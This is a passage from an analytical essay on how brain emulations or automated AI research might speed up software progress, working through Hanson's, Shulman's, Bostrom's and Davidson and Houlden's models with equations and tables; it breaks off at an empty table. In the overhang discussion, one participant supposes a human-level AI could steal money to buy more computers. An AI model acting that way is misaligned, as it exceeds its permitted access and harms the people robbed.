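Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries has held up less well than the rest of his argument. *AGI Timelines* pointed out one weakness early on. Hanson took the median of what researchers said about their own subfields, which makes sense if human-level AI needs success in most of them. But if each subfield pursues its own method, one that works can make the others obsolete, and the median then mostly describes methods that failed. The critique gave the example of genetic algorithms, which by 2016 looked obsolete beside neural networks. It estimated a chance of perhaps 15 per cent that Hanson was basically right about the timing of ordinary AI, given his assumptions about emulations.

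A larger survey in 2016 asked the same kind of question, and the answers implied much less time until human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from all the responses to get 36 years, counting from 2020. Answers from respondents who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years. Hanson had also asked people with long experience, which may explain part of the gap between the surveys. Answers about machine learning as a whole, instead of a narrow subfield, implied 32 years. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating, as did 44 per cent of those who answered that question in Hanson's survey.

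Applying Hanson's argument to 36 years gives only 2.4 doublings of the economy. If emulations arrived halfway through, the remaining 1.2 doublings would take about five weeks. Even by Hanson's measure, the typical emulation would then experience little more than a century before ordinary AI arrived.

Language models have since made the premise look even weaker. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers Hanson asked, had put progress towards human-level analogical reasoning at 5 per cent in twenty years. A reader later gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles used to study such reasoning, and it got nine right. Ten puzzles prove little about analogy in general, but OpenAI had trained the model to predict text, not to solve letter puzzles, so this is the kind of case the critique described, in which one method overtakes many specialised ones. Other readers have said that the argument has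 aged badly. Hanson has changed his view much less. In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans* he says that human-level AI will probably not arrive until 2150, and recalls leaving graduate school in 1983 because of impressive AI demonstrations that turned out to mean less than he had thought.

If the first premise fails, the structure of his argument can still hold. Fewer doublings shorten the time after emulations arrive but don't change the factor by which emulations speed up AI. However, with fewer doublings, it matters more which of several possible meanings "halfway" has.

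### What "halfway" leaves to do

Hanson measures the distance in economic doublings. Software researchers would more naturally count orders of magnitude of improvement, and by that count the second half is usually harder than the first. Suppose a project has to raise its software level 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, with a constant staff and constant computers. Under the growth law from the previous section, the research effort needed to take software from one level to another is proportional to

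$$S_{\text{end}}^{\,\beta} - S_{\text{start}}^{\,\beta}$$

With β at 0.25, improving the software from 1 to 10,000 takes 10 − 1 = 9 units of effort. At the midpoint, where the software is 100 times as good as at the beginning, the project has used only 2.16 units, so 76 per cent of the effort remains. At the start of the last order of magnitude, 49 per cent remains. If β were zero, exactly half the effort would remain at the midpoint, and if β were 0.5, 91 per cent would.

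For the next table, we assume that the whole AI project would take forty years without emulations, that emulations make the work ten times as fast, and that their number stays constant after they arrive.

| Orders of magnitude already covered | Effort remaining | Years left at the old pace | Years left with emulations | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 of 4 | 97% | 38.8 | 3.9 | 35.0 |
| 2 of 4 | 76% | 30.4 | 3.0 | 27.4 |
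| 3 of 4 | 49% | 19.5 | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| 3.6 of 4 | 23% | 9.1 | 0.9 | 8.2 |

Emulations save fewer years the later they arrive, as in Hanson's version, but the saving shrinks more slowly at first. A project that has made nine tenths of its progress, measured in orders of magnitude, still has almost a quarter of its work left. People who judge progress by the quality of the software will therefore tend to underestimate how much time extra labour can save late in a project.

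The gap is wider still if research effort has grown along with the economy. Suppose effort doubled with each of Hanson's twenty economic doublings, and AI needed this growth to advance steadily. Each doubling would then involve about as much work as all the earlier ones together, so by the tenth the field would have done only a thousandth of the total work. To finish in Hanson's ten months, research effort would have to keep doubling every month. If it jumped 180-fold when emulations arrived and stayed there, the remaining work would take more than 120 years.

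### Emulations that improve emulations

The workforce could keep growing if emulations made themselves cheaper to run. Carl Shulman modelled this in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 guest post in Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013). The model starts when running an emulated engineer first costs less than hiring a human one. The few thousand people who developed the software to that point are still improving it. From then on, the project is short of computers instead of experts, because it can copy its best engineers onto any machine it can get.

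Shulman's model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge *s* is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulation software. The hardware base *h* is the amount of computing hardware the project has. Efficiency *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. The project therefore has *h* times *e* researchers at work, and its knowledge grows at the rate

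$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)$$

He treats *h* as fixed in the short run. He writes that a steady doubling requires *e* to be a very specific function of *s*, which differs for each *h*. Improvement slows to a crawl with much less hardware and explodes immediately with ten times as much. A reader asked at the time whether anyone could explain this with equations.

The simplest choice is to let efficiency rise as a power of knowledge, *e* = *c s*^θ, where *c* is a constant. The exponent θ is the *r* of emulation software. If θ is not 1, the solution is

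$$s(t) = \left[s_0^{\,1-\theta} + (1-\theta)\,c\,h\,t\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\theta}}$$

where *s*₀ is the stock of knowledge at the beginning. If θ is below 1, knowledge grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If θ is 1, the solution is *s*(*t*) = *s*₀ exp(*cht*), which doubles at regular intervals. If θ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and *s* becomes infinite after the finite time

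$$t^{*} = \frac{s_0}{(\theta-1)\,h\,e(s_0)}$$

No real project reaches infinity, so something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, must stop the growth first.

In these solutions the hardware base only multiplies time, so ten times the hardware makes every stage ten times as fast and leaves the order of events unchanged. Shulman's claim that each *h* needs a different function is therefore true only if the function has to produce a particular doubling time. With θ at 1, growth is exponential on any amount of hardware.

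His contrast between a crawl and an explosion still makes sense when measured in years. Suppose human engineers have put 30,000 researcher-years into emulation software, for example 3,000 people working for ten years. The table shows how long the emulations then take to make themselves ten times as efficient, and how long they take to do it again.

| θ | Starting with 1,000 emulations | Starting with 1,000,000 emulations |
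|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 540 years, then 5,400 years | 6.5 months, then 5.4 years |
| 1 | 69 years, then 69 years | 25 days, then 25 days |
| 2 | 21 years, then 6.5 years | 7.5 days, then 2.4 days |

A thousand emulations need thirty years to match the research that people have already done, and a million need eleven days. If θ is 2, the process accelerates on either amount of hardware, but on the smaller amount nobody would notice the acceleration for decades. If θ is 0.5, the process always slows down, yet the larger project still becomes ten times as efficient within seven months. So at a given level of knowledge, the hardware determines how soon the next improvement comes, and θ determines whether the one after that takes less time or more.

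The model makes at least two generous assumptions. The first is that a million emulations add a million researcher-years every year, with no duplicated work. With Davidson and Houlden's allowance for duplication, a thousand times as many researchers would be only about 63 times as fast, and θ would have to exceed 1.7, not 1, for progress to accelerate. The second is that all the hardware is used to run researchers. Hanson, whom the post quotes, expected developers to try many ways of cutting corners and to check each time that the emulation stayed sane. These checks also require running emulations, which leaves less hardware for the researchers. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of easy gains at first, and then gains that were hard to find. In the model, θ would therefore start high and then fall, so a project with plenty of hardware could have a short explosion followed by a long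 slow period.

Shulman thought the hardware would be easy to get. A government could give emulations much of its country's server capacity, enough to run many millions of copies at human speed. A company acting alone could sell music, games and books made by its emulations and spend the proceeds on computers. The amount of hardware available at the start also depends on which technology matures last. *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, a post from Hanson's blog, argues that the arrival of emulations is least disruptive if computing power comes last and most disruptive if models of brain cells do. In the first case, the earliest emulations are scarce and expensive. In the second, cheap computers are already in place when the cell models are finished, so *h* is large from the first day.

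Emulations can give an AI project more help if they improve their own software first. If they become a hundred times as efficient, the same computers can supply a hundred times the labour. With the 0.3 power from the previous section, that would make AI progress about four times as fast as with the original number of emulations. This is worth a delay of some months if the AI still has decades to go, but hardly worth it if the AI is nearly finished.

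### When emulations might arrive, and what they would cost

All of this assumes that emulations come before full automation of AI research. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons gives dates he calls optimistic. He expects a convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and one of a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later and cost ten times as much. Both emulations depend on somebody first emulating a brain of fewer than a million neurons. Scientists think they could do this for a fruit fly or a young zebrafish within three to eight years, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

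Nobody has yet produced a working emulation of even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, although researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They note that imaging a human brain in enough detail within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how each neuron behaves, and they expect that recording every cell in a living human brain will never be feasible. Modellers would have to infer the behaviour from structure, which no one can do reliably yet.

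The first human emulation might not be a capable researcher either. Schons expects it to combine data from many people, so it would not have the memories or skills of any one engineer, and somebody would have to train it. For that, it would have to be able to learn. In the two scenarios for which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate computing needs, the emulations cannot form new memories, because the models leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store them.

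The computing power needed to run an emulation is even less certain than when emulation will arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second for a human brain, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's competence in a brain-like way. Schons estimates that a whole human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 10^19 operations per second and 20,000 GPUs, the processors that also run AI models. Much of the difficulty is in storing and moving the data rather than in doing the arithmetic.

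If a GPU rents for two dollars an hour, one such emulation costs $40,000 an hour at human speed. That is 200 times the cost of a human engineer at $200 an hour, so Shulman's process could not begin until the software or the hardware had improved 200-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that computing only when a neuron fires might cut the number of operations by a couple of orders of magnitude, though the emulation would still need as much memory.

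This uncertainty has a large effect on Shulman's model. By Schons's figures, Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs built by the AI company xAI, could run five emulations, which would take 6,000 years to do the 30,000 researcher-years of work in the earlier example. By Carlsmith's figure, the same cluster has enough raw computing power for about 100,000 emulations, which would take less than four months. But Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities, and a program that efficient might no longer be a copy of anyone's brain.

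Speed is a further problem for Hanson's thousand subjective years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the largest brain simulation so far, which modelled 86 billion simplified neurons, with wiring guessed from brain scans, on about 14,000 GPUs. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a living brain. Simulations usually update every neuron once per tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At 1,200 times human speed, the computers would have to finish each update in 83 billionths of a second, during which light travels 25 metres. Neurons simulated across a machine the size of a data centre could not all exchange signals that quickly, so fast emulations would need much more compact hardware or a different method.

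These estimates make it unlikely that emulations will be the first large supply of human-level research labour. To be first, they would have to arrive on Schons's optimistic schedule and become a few hundred times cheaper, and ordinary AI, which already does part of the work of AI research, would have to take more than twenty years to become able to do the rest. Schons doubts that AI can greatly speed up the development of emulations, because it depends on handling brain tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how quickly that can be done.

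If emulations did come first, humans would by then have worked on AI for two more decades, so the project might be nearly finished, with few years left for the emulations to save. But if AI still couldn't replace human AI researchers after those two decades, that would suggest that the remaining steps were harder than they look now, leaving more work for the emulations to speed up.

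## What earlier AI has already contributed before full automation

AI systems take over a project's research piece by piece, whereas emulated researchers would join it as a new workforce. By the time a company can hand over all of its research to AI, weaker systems will have been doing some of it for years. Davidson and Houlden give the example of an AI that makes software progress 30 times as fast as people alone would. If earlier systems had already made progress 10 times as fast, the new AI would only triple the pace when it takes over.

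If weaker AI has already made research ten times as fast as people working alone, full automation that makes it thirty times as fast only triples the pace of the month before. The earlier help also leaves much less work for full automation to do. Suppose people alone would need twenty years to reach some target. With no earlier help, full automation reaches it in eight months, which saves more than nineteen years. If weaker AI has first worked on the problem for eighteen months at ten times the human pace, it has done fifteen of the twenty years' work. Full automation finishes the rest in two months, where the weaker AI would have taken six, so full automation saves four months.

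The weaker systems will also have found the easiest improvements. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by lowering *r*, which must exceed one for progress to accelerate. They first estimate *r* at 1.7, then assume that it falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of software progress. They assume about three orders of magnitude of progress before full automation, which brings *r* down to 1.2. With their other median values, software has to double eight times before the pace of progress doubles if *r* is 1.7, and twenty times if *r* is 1.2. The progress made before full automation can therefore weaken the acceleration that follows, as well as shrink the jump.

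### A boost that grows over five years

In their main simulation, Davidson and Houlden begin at full automation and apply the whole speed-up at once. They also run a variant, called "gradual boost", that starts from today's AI. At first, AI adds 10 per cent to the usual rate of software progress. The boost then rises in a straight line for five years to a final value, which they draw at random for each run from the same range as before, 2 to 32. They tie the rise to the growth of compute, which doubles twelve times in those five years and then stops growing.

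If the final speed-up is 8-fold, AI progress is about 3.9 times as fast after two years and 6.6 times as fast after four. The speed-up grows by only about a fifth in the last year before full automation.

The variant starts earlier, when more easy improvements are left, so it uses a median *r* of 1.7 and puts the effective limits of software three orders of magnitude further away. The table shows the probability in the simulations that software improvements alone will compress several years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into a much shorter time.

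| Progress and time | Main simulation | Gradual boost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth within one year | 56% | 59% |
| 3 years' worth within four months | 41% | 48% |
| 10 years' worth within one year | 17% | 32% |
| 10 years' worth within four months | 12% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden conclude in both versions that three years of progress in one year is likely but ten is not. The chance of three years' progress hardly changes between the versions, but the chance of ten almost doubles, to about one in three. They think this is probably because of the more favourable values for *r* and the limits.

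The variant is a poor test of the effect of earlier AI help, because two of its assumptions don't fit a gradual start. First, it allows three orders of magnitude for software progress before full automation, but five years at the recent pace would use up two and a half of them even without help from AI. A boost that rises from 1.1 to 8 over those five years averages about 4.5 and would produce more than eleven orders of magnitude. Even a boost that rises only to 2 would produce nearly four.

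The other is the rule for how quickly software doubles, which comes from the main simulation. In that simulation, AI does all the research, so research labour grows in proportion to software. The variant applies the rule from the first day, when AI adds only 10 per cent. With *r* at 1.7, each doubling takes 8 per cent less time than the one before, even without the rising boost, so much of the acceleration can happen years before full automation. The results count the fastest year in each run, even if it comes before full automation. The higher chance of ten years' progress in one year is therefore weak evidence that gradual automation makes the change more dramatic.

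### The work left to people

How much weaker AI can speed up research depends on what it leaves for people to do. Suppose a researcher's project takes 100 days, one step after another, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the steps instantly. The researcher still needs ten days, so the project goes ten times as fast. If *f* is the share of the original time that AI removes, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

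This gives 2 if *f* is 50 per cent, 10 if it is 90 per cent and 100 if it is 99 per cent. Computer designers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay by a language-model researcher, applies it to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The formula assumes that the project still consists of the same steps, that each step starts only after the previous one ends, and that people do their own steps no faster than they used to. The share *f* is a share of time, so an AI that writes 90 per cent of a laboratory's code brings *f* to 90 per cent only if writing code used to take up all of the laboratory's time. Time spent waiting for an experiment to finish counts towards the part that remains, unless AI shortens the experiment.

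A real AI also needs some time for its share of the work. If it does that share *s* times as fast as a person, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

The next table compares an AI that works instantly with one that works at 30 times human speed. The last column shows how much faster the project becomes when each AI takes over the remaining steps.

| Share of time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI's work is instant | Speed-up if AI is 30 times as fast | Jump when AI takes over the rest |
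|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 15.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 23 | 1.3 |

Earlier automation reduces the final jump, but slowly at first. A laboratory can hand half of its working time to AI and still face a fifteenfold jump. In this section's opening example, where the pace goes from 10 times to 30 times, AI would already have to be doing about 93 per cent of the work.

The formula so far describes a single researcher, who carries on with whatever the AI cannot do, but larger laboratories have specialists. Suppose one employs 90 programmers and 10 people who decide which experiments to run, and AI takes over the programming. Each idea now reaches a result sooner, but if the ten were already fully busy, they come up with no more ideas a year than before, so the laboratory gets no more results. Its output rises only if the programmers move to choosing experiments, the task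 that limits it. If all 90 did this as well as the original ten, ten times as many people would be choosing experiments. Even then, if the laboratory had no more computers than before, progress would only about double, using Davidson and Houlden's constants.

The laboratory could also get a larger speed-up than the formula gives by changing its methods. If programming takes almost no effort, the laboratory can try a hundred small variants of an idea where a good researcher would once have picked three. AI work then replaces some of the scarce human judgement, provided there are enough computers to run all the trials.

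Interconnects doubts that many people could use so much AI labour. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents working on parts of a problem. Some people get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on test data, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. The essay estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the challenge lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. It therefore expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments, and AI progress to look closer to linear than exponential.

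This is a good account of research in which people still assign the tasks. It is less convincing as a permanent limit, because Interconnects also expects AI to move from writing low-level code to choosing model designs, and *f* rises each time AI takes over another kind of decision. The essay also warns that AI systems will have trouble coordinating large numbers of agents, but it gives no evidence of how much. If human judgement is the last bottleneck, we should expect a larger jump in speed when AI supplies it. A laboratory where such judgement takes up a tenth of the original time would go from 7.7 times its original pace to 30 times. But an AI with good judgement might still have to wait for experiments.

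### Which milestone counts as automation

The size of the final jump also depends on what people mean by full automation. If they mean an AI that can match one human researcher, the jump depends on how many copies the company can run. With the constants Davidson and Houlden use, adding one such AI, working at human speed, to a company with 1,000 researchers would make progress about 0.03 per cent faster. Adding one for every researcher would make progress 23 per cent faster. If each AI replaced a researcher instead, the pace would not change.

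The 30-by-30 definition also specifies the quantity. The table compares it with the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, two milestones from Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for AI 2027. The superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human at choosing experiments.

| Milestone | What AI does | Estimated pace |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, with one AI beside each researcher | All research tasks, at the level and speed of the people it joins | 1.2 |
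| Full automation of coding | Programming only, with many fast copies | 5 |
| 30-by-30 | All research tasks, with 900 times the labour | 8 (15 by the formula) |
| Full automation, with the best human's choice of experiments | All research tasks, as well as the best researcher and with many fast copies | 25 |

The ratios between these estimates are rough, because the estimates come from different methods and Davidson and Houlden's median of 8 already allows for easy improvements that weaker AI has used up. The choice of milestone still makes a large difference. A company that had automated its coding would already be working at 5 times the old pace. Reaching the 30-by-30 median would multiply that pace by only 1.6, while reaching the superhuman researcher would multiply it by 5.

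The milestones' names are also a poor guide to their order. The 30-by-30 AI does every research task, but Davidson and Houlden think it is probably closer to the superhuman coder than to the superhuman researcher. They expect one researcher as able as the best human to be worth much more than 30 average ones, and the 30-by-30 AI is only as capable as the people it replaces. A company could therefore automate all of its research before getting most of the speed-up.

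Getting from one milestone to the next would also take time. If people alone would need three years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, a laboratory working at five times their pace would need about seven months. If systems in between could partly choose experiments, the speed-up would rise gradually from 5 to 25 over those months.

### Bostrom's crossover

Bostrom's crossover is the point at which an AI supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it. *Superintelligence 6* describes his picture, in which AI passes human level, reaches the crossover some time later, and then matches the combined ability of human civilisation. After the crossover, each improvement to the AI adds to the effort that goes into the next one, and he expected this feedback to drive most of the progress.

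The summary uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from this point. Suppose Google makes web search 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time, a couple of minutes a day, searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so they make the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did nearly everything for its employees, from planning their meals to organising their thoughts, making all those products 10 per cent better might make the employees close to 10 per cent more productive.

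The same arithmetic as in the previous tables raises a difficulty for the idea of a crossover. If the steps have to follow one another, the AI may do most of the work while people still take up most of the time. In that case, a large improvement in the AI does little to speed up the next one. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the original work at 30 times human speed, so that the laboratory works 7.7 times as fast as before. If the AI then doubles in speed, the laboratory's speed-up rises only to 8.7.

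Bostrom's argument also requires the crossover to come fairly soon after human level. *Superintelligence 6* breaks the argument into steps and calls the most controversial one the claim that, if the ratio of effort to difficulty is high, either growth will be explosive before the crossover or the crossover will already be close. One commenter accepts that investors would put more effort into a promising AI, but points out that many projects attract more effort without coming to supply about as much of their own input as the rest of the world does. The commenter also objects that Bostrom says neither how much the effort would grow nor where the crossover lies.

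Evidence that extra investment speeds up technical progress is mixed. The summary's author chose renewable energy as an example before looking at the results. Public funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but technical progress responded surprisingly little, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. A commenter replied that genome sequencing did speed up as expected, because several technical options were already available when the Human Genome Project brought in money. These two cases can't show what would happen in AI, but they suggest that money helps most where promising methods already exist.

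### Unused hardware and unread text

Bostrom gave another reason to expect fast progress at human level, which was that a new AI might find hardware and text that nobody had yet put to use. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, calls the unused hardware a computing overhang. If the algorithms for general intelligence are extremely hard to find and computers keep getting cheaper for decades in the meantime, there will already be enough cheap hardware to run enormous numbers of human-level AIs when someone finds them. Copies could soon outnumber people, and they might think thousands or millions of times as fast.

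The 2014 reading group replied that a project would have used these resources on its way to human level, and this has held up for text. The argument about hardware is that if more computers are cheap and useful, and can partly make up for weaker software, it would be surprising if the developers had not already bought a lot of them. Another comment was that both gains happen only once. Hardware may keep improving afterwards, but that would help other software projects just as much.

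Other participants tried to defend the overhang. One suggested that weaker AIs might be unable to use the resources, for example because they could not read, or because the right algorithm would not work until it was complete. The same participant conceded that someone would still have to explain why the ability would appear so suddenly, and also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more computers. That would help a small group in a basement much more than a government project that already had enough money.

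Another defence of Bostrom accepts that the project has been using its resources all along. Suppose an AI has vast hardware and reads far faster than any person, and only the quality of its thinking falls short of a human's. By the time that quality reaches human level, the AI as a whole will be well beyond human ability. This seems right, but such an AI would have been a very useful researcher even before then. Some of the speed-up would therefore already have happened, so the defence helps Bostrom less than it appears to.

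The most specific defence was that first versions of software tend to be inefficient, because programmers get something working before they make it fast. One participant had often seen later changes make programs about a thousand times as fast. If a company or government also spent $100 billion on hardware, where the first system had used $100 million, capacity would grow by another factor of a thousand. Together these changes would give the AI a million times the capacity within about two years, without any self-improvement.

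When asked where the figures came from, the participant cited experience with database queries and large matrices but made no guarantees. Others asked why developers would have left so much optimisation undone until their AI reached human level. The question is fair when a company already sells weaker versions of its AI, because every gain in efficiency saves it money. The factor of a thousand for hardware likewise assumes that the first system uses much less hardware than its owners could afford.

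AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also finds the arguments for a large jump near human level unconvincing, though it treats the question as open. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement, so earlier help from AI makes the measured jump smaller. An improvement that would take people alone ten years is a ten-year jump if people did all the earlier work, but only a one-year jump at the recent rate if AI had already sped up progress tenfold.

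One part of the hardware argument still holds after the reading group's reply. Training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a human-level AI has enough hardware to run many copies. In what they call a toy calculation, Davidson and Houlden assume that training such a system takes 10^28 operations and that it then does as much as a human expert with the same amount of computation. They put a human's lifetime learning at 10^24 operations, or about 10^15 a second over thirty years. If the training took four months, the company's computers can do about 10^21 operations a second, enough for a million copies at human speed. At 900 units of labour for each person replaced, a million copies would meet the 30-by-30 definition for a company with about 1,100 researchers.

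Even if the company had used all its resources well, it could not have run human-level AI researchers on this hardware any earlier, because it had no such AI. It could have run weaker systems on the same machines, and the size of the jump when better ones replace them depends on how much the weaker ones had already sped up its research. Running a million AI researchers would also take up every computer the company used for training, leaving none for their experiments.

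## How much room for improvement is left

However many AI researchers a company runs, they can improve its software only until it reaches effective limits. Such limits exist, because no program will ever make a pocket calculator think like an expert, but nobody knows where they are. Davidson and Houlden put them 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software a company would have at full automation. They measure this distance in training efficiency, counting gains that make an AI more capable for the same training computation, not gains that reduce the computation needed to train the same AI.

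### From full automation to the human brain

They use human learning as an intermediate reference point. In the toy calculation from the previous section, the AI takes 10^28 operations to train and a person's lifetime learning takes 10^24, so the AI is four orders of magnitude less efficient. They allow for a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude because both numbers are very uncertain.

The size of this gap depends on how the company reached full automation. If it needed 10^30 operations, its software is six orders of magnitude behind the brain. If better algorithms let it get there with 10^26, the gap is only two. So a company that automates its research by buying many computers leaves its AI researchers more room to improve the software than one that gets there through better algorithms.

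### Beyond the brain

The brain is not the best possible learner either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it and estimate how much each could raise learning efficiency.

| Source of gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 | Calculation borrowed from language models |
| Less time spent on irrelevant material | 3 to 10 | Rough count of hours |
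| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | Guess |
| Escape from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | Guess |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | Guess from differences between people |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | Guess |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 | Guess |

The largest item comes from Chinchilla scaling, a rule named after a 2022 language model. The rule is to train a model on about twenty tokens, or pieces of text, for each of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses and, at one data point a second, takes in about 10^9 data points in thirty years. Under the rule, a network of that size needs 2 × 10^15 data points, which would take more than sixty million years to collect at the same rate. A much smaller network trained on much more data could perform as well with far less computation.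 The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated the reduction at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

This estimate looks more solid than the other items because it comes from a calculation, but the calculation treats a synapse as a parameter and a second of experience as one token. It also implies, surprisingly, that if the brain is four orders of magnitude more efficient than the AI despite having too little data for its size, its algorithm would be about 8.5 orders better with the right amount. AI companies already choose the balance between model size and data deliberately, so they would have to find nearly all of that gain elsewhere. Perhaps that much improvement is available, or perhaps the rule for balancing model size and data doesn't apply to brains.

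There is less evidence for the other items. A machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on relevant study, and the best teachers show how much good material helps. Signals in a brain travel slowly, each synapse can respond only to what happens near it, and the brain, unlike a language model, can't use one set of learned connections in several places. Evolution also leaves bad designs in place, such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but they give little indication of whether it would be threefold or a hundredfold.

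The low estimates multiply to nearly four orders of magnitude and the high ones to nearly fourteen. Davidson and Houlden thought fourteen was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the high estimate to ten. That cut was a judgement, and it is about as large as their whole low estimate. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI and the brain gives the total of 6 to 16.

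Measured progress is much smaller than their estimated range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The largest gain they could find in Epoch's data was two orders of magnitude over three years, in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. They translate the range into 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. But they attribute only half of that progress to software, so at the recent pace software alone would need 12 to 32 years to achieve the same gain.

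### Estimating the returns to research

How fast a company would cover that distance depends on *r*, the returns to software research. Davidson and Houlden begin with Epoch's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, and then adjust this figure five times.

| Adjustment | Change | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | – | 1.4 |
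| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Further gains after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No larger hardware to invent algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Progress before full automation uses up easy gains | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Converting gains in training efficiency into an equivalent increase in AI researchers doubles the figure to 2.8. If a company can train twice as efficiently, it can build a smarter AI with the same computers, and a smarter AI is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. Davidson and Houlden estimated how many doublings in the number of copies would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. They got about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and settled on 2.

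They then add something for fine-tuning, better prompts and the software around a finished model, which the vision data don't include. The next two adjustments lower the estimate, because the data come from years when computing power was growing. That growth let researchers run more experiments each year and find algorithms that worked only on machines larger than any used before, and both advantages disappear if hardware is fixed.

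Davidson and Houlden estimate the effect of larger machines by comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured only the computation needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every sixteen months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply *r* by nine sixteenths. According to Eth and Davidson, OpenAI's figure reflects a 44-fold fall in the necessary computation between 2012 and 2019. They also report that training efficiency doubled every 4 to 6 months in language translation, every 25 days in the video game Dota and about every 8 months (plausibly 5 to 14) in language models. A ratio taken from image recognition may therefore be a poor guide to the software of a future AI researcher.

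The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, so the result is sensitive to each. If the small experiments were right and the conversion factor is 1.7 instead of 2, the final *r* is almost exactly one. If the studies of human productivity were right, it is 1.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for errors of this size by drawing *r* from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6 in their simulation. This gives a 58 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first.

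They also check their answer by leaving out gains in capability and counting only how many copies a company can run. This gives an *r* between 1 and 2, which they take as a sign that *r* may well exceed 1 even without the speculative conversion. But the check doesn't adjust for fixed hardware or earlier progress. Applying the same reductions as in the table would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the case for an accelerating process depends heavily on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

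The reduction for experiments looks small too. Davidson and Houlden's model gives labour and compute equal shares in research. If compute for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, half of the measured progress would be due to compute, and *r* should have fallen from 4 to 2 rather than to 3. It would then end at about 0.8. They justify the smaller cut by pointing out that companies can run no more experiments near the size of their largest models than they used to, and that work on finished models needs fewer experiments. The size of the initial jump also depends on this disagreement about small and large experiments.

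*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a larger deduction. It starts from growth rates at an AI laboratory, which were about 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software. With two thirds of the weight on compute and one third on labour, total research input grew at about 1.15, slightly faster than software. AI researchers would add only to labour, so *r* comes out at about 0.3. The growth rates are approximate, and the paper proposes collecting better data, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they achieve.

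### How returns fall as software improves

Even if *r* is 1.7 today, it may not stay there until full automation. Davidson and Houlden expect returns to fall because most fields of research have steeper diminishing returns than software, and software may come to resemble them. Eth and Davidson report a study of algorithms in general that fits this expectation. It found that, for problems with very large datasets, nearly half the classes of algorithm had seen almost no gain in efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

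To turn this into a number, Davidson and Houlden suppose that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that *r* falls in a straight line to zero over that distance. After *x* further orders of magnitude of progress,

$$r = 1.7\left(1 - \frac{x}{10}\right) = 1.7 - 0.17x$$

| Software progress before full automation | *r* at full automation | Progress after the initial jump |
|---|---|---|
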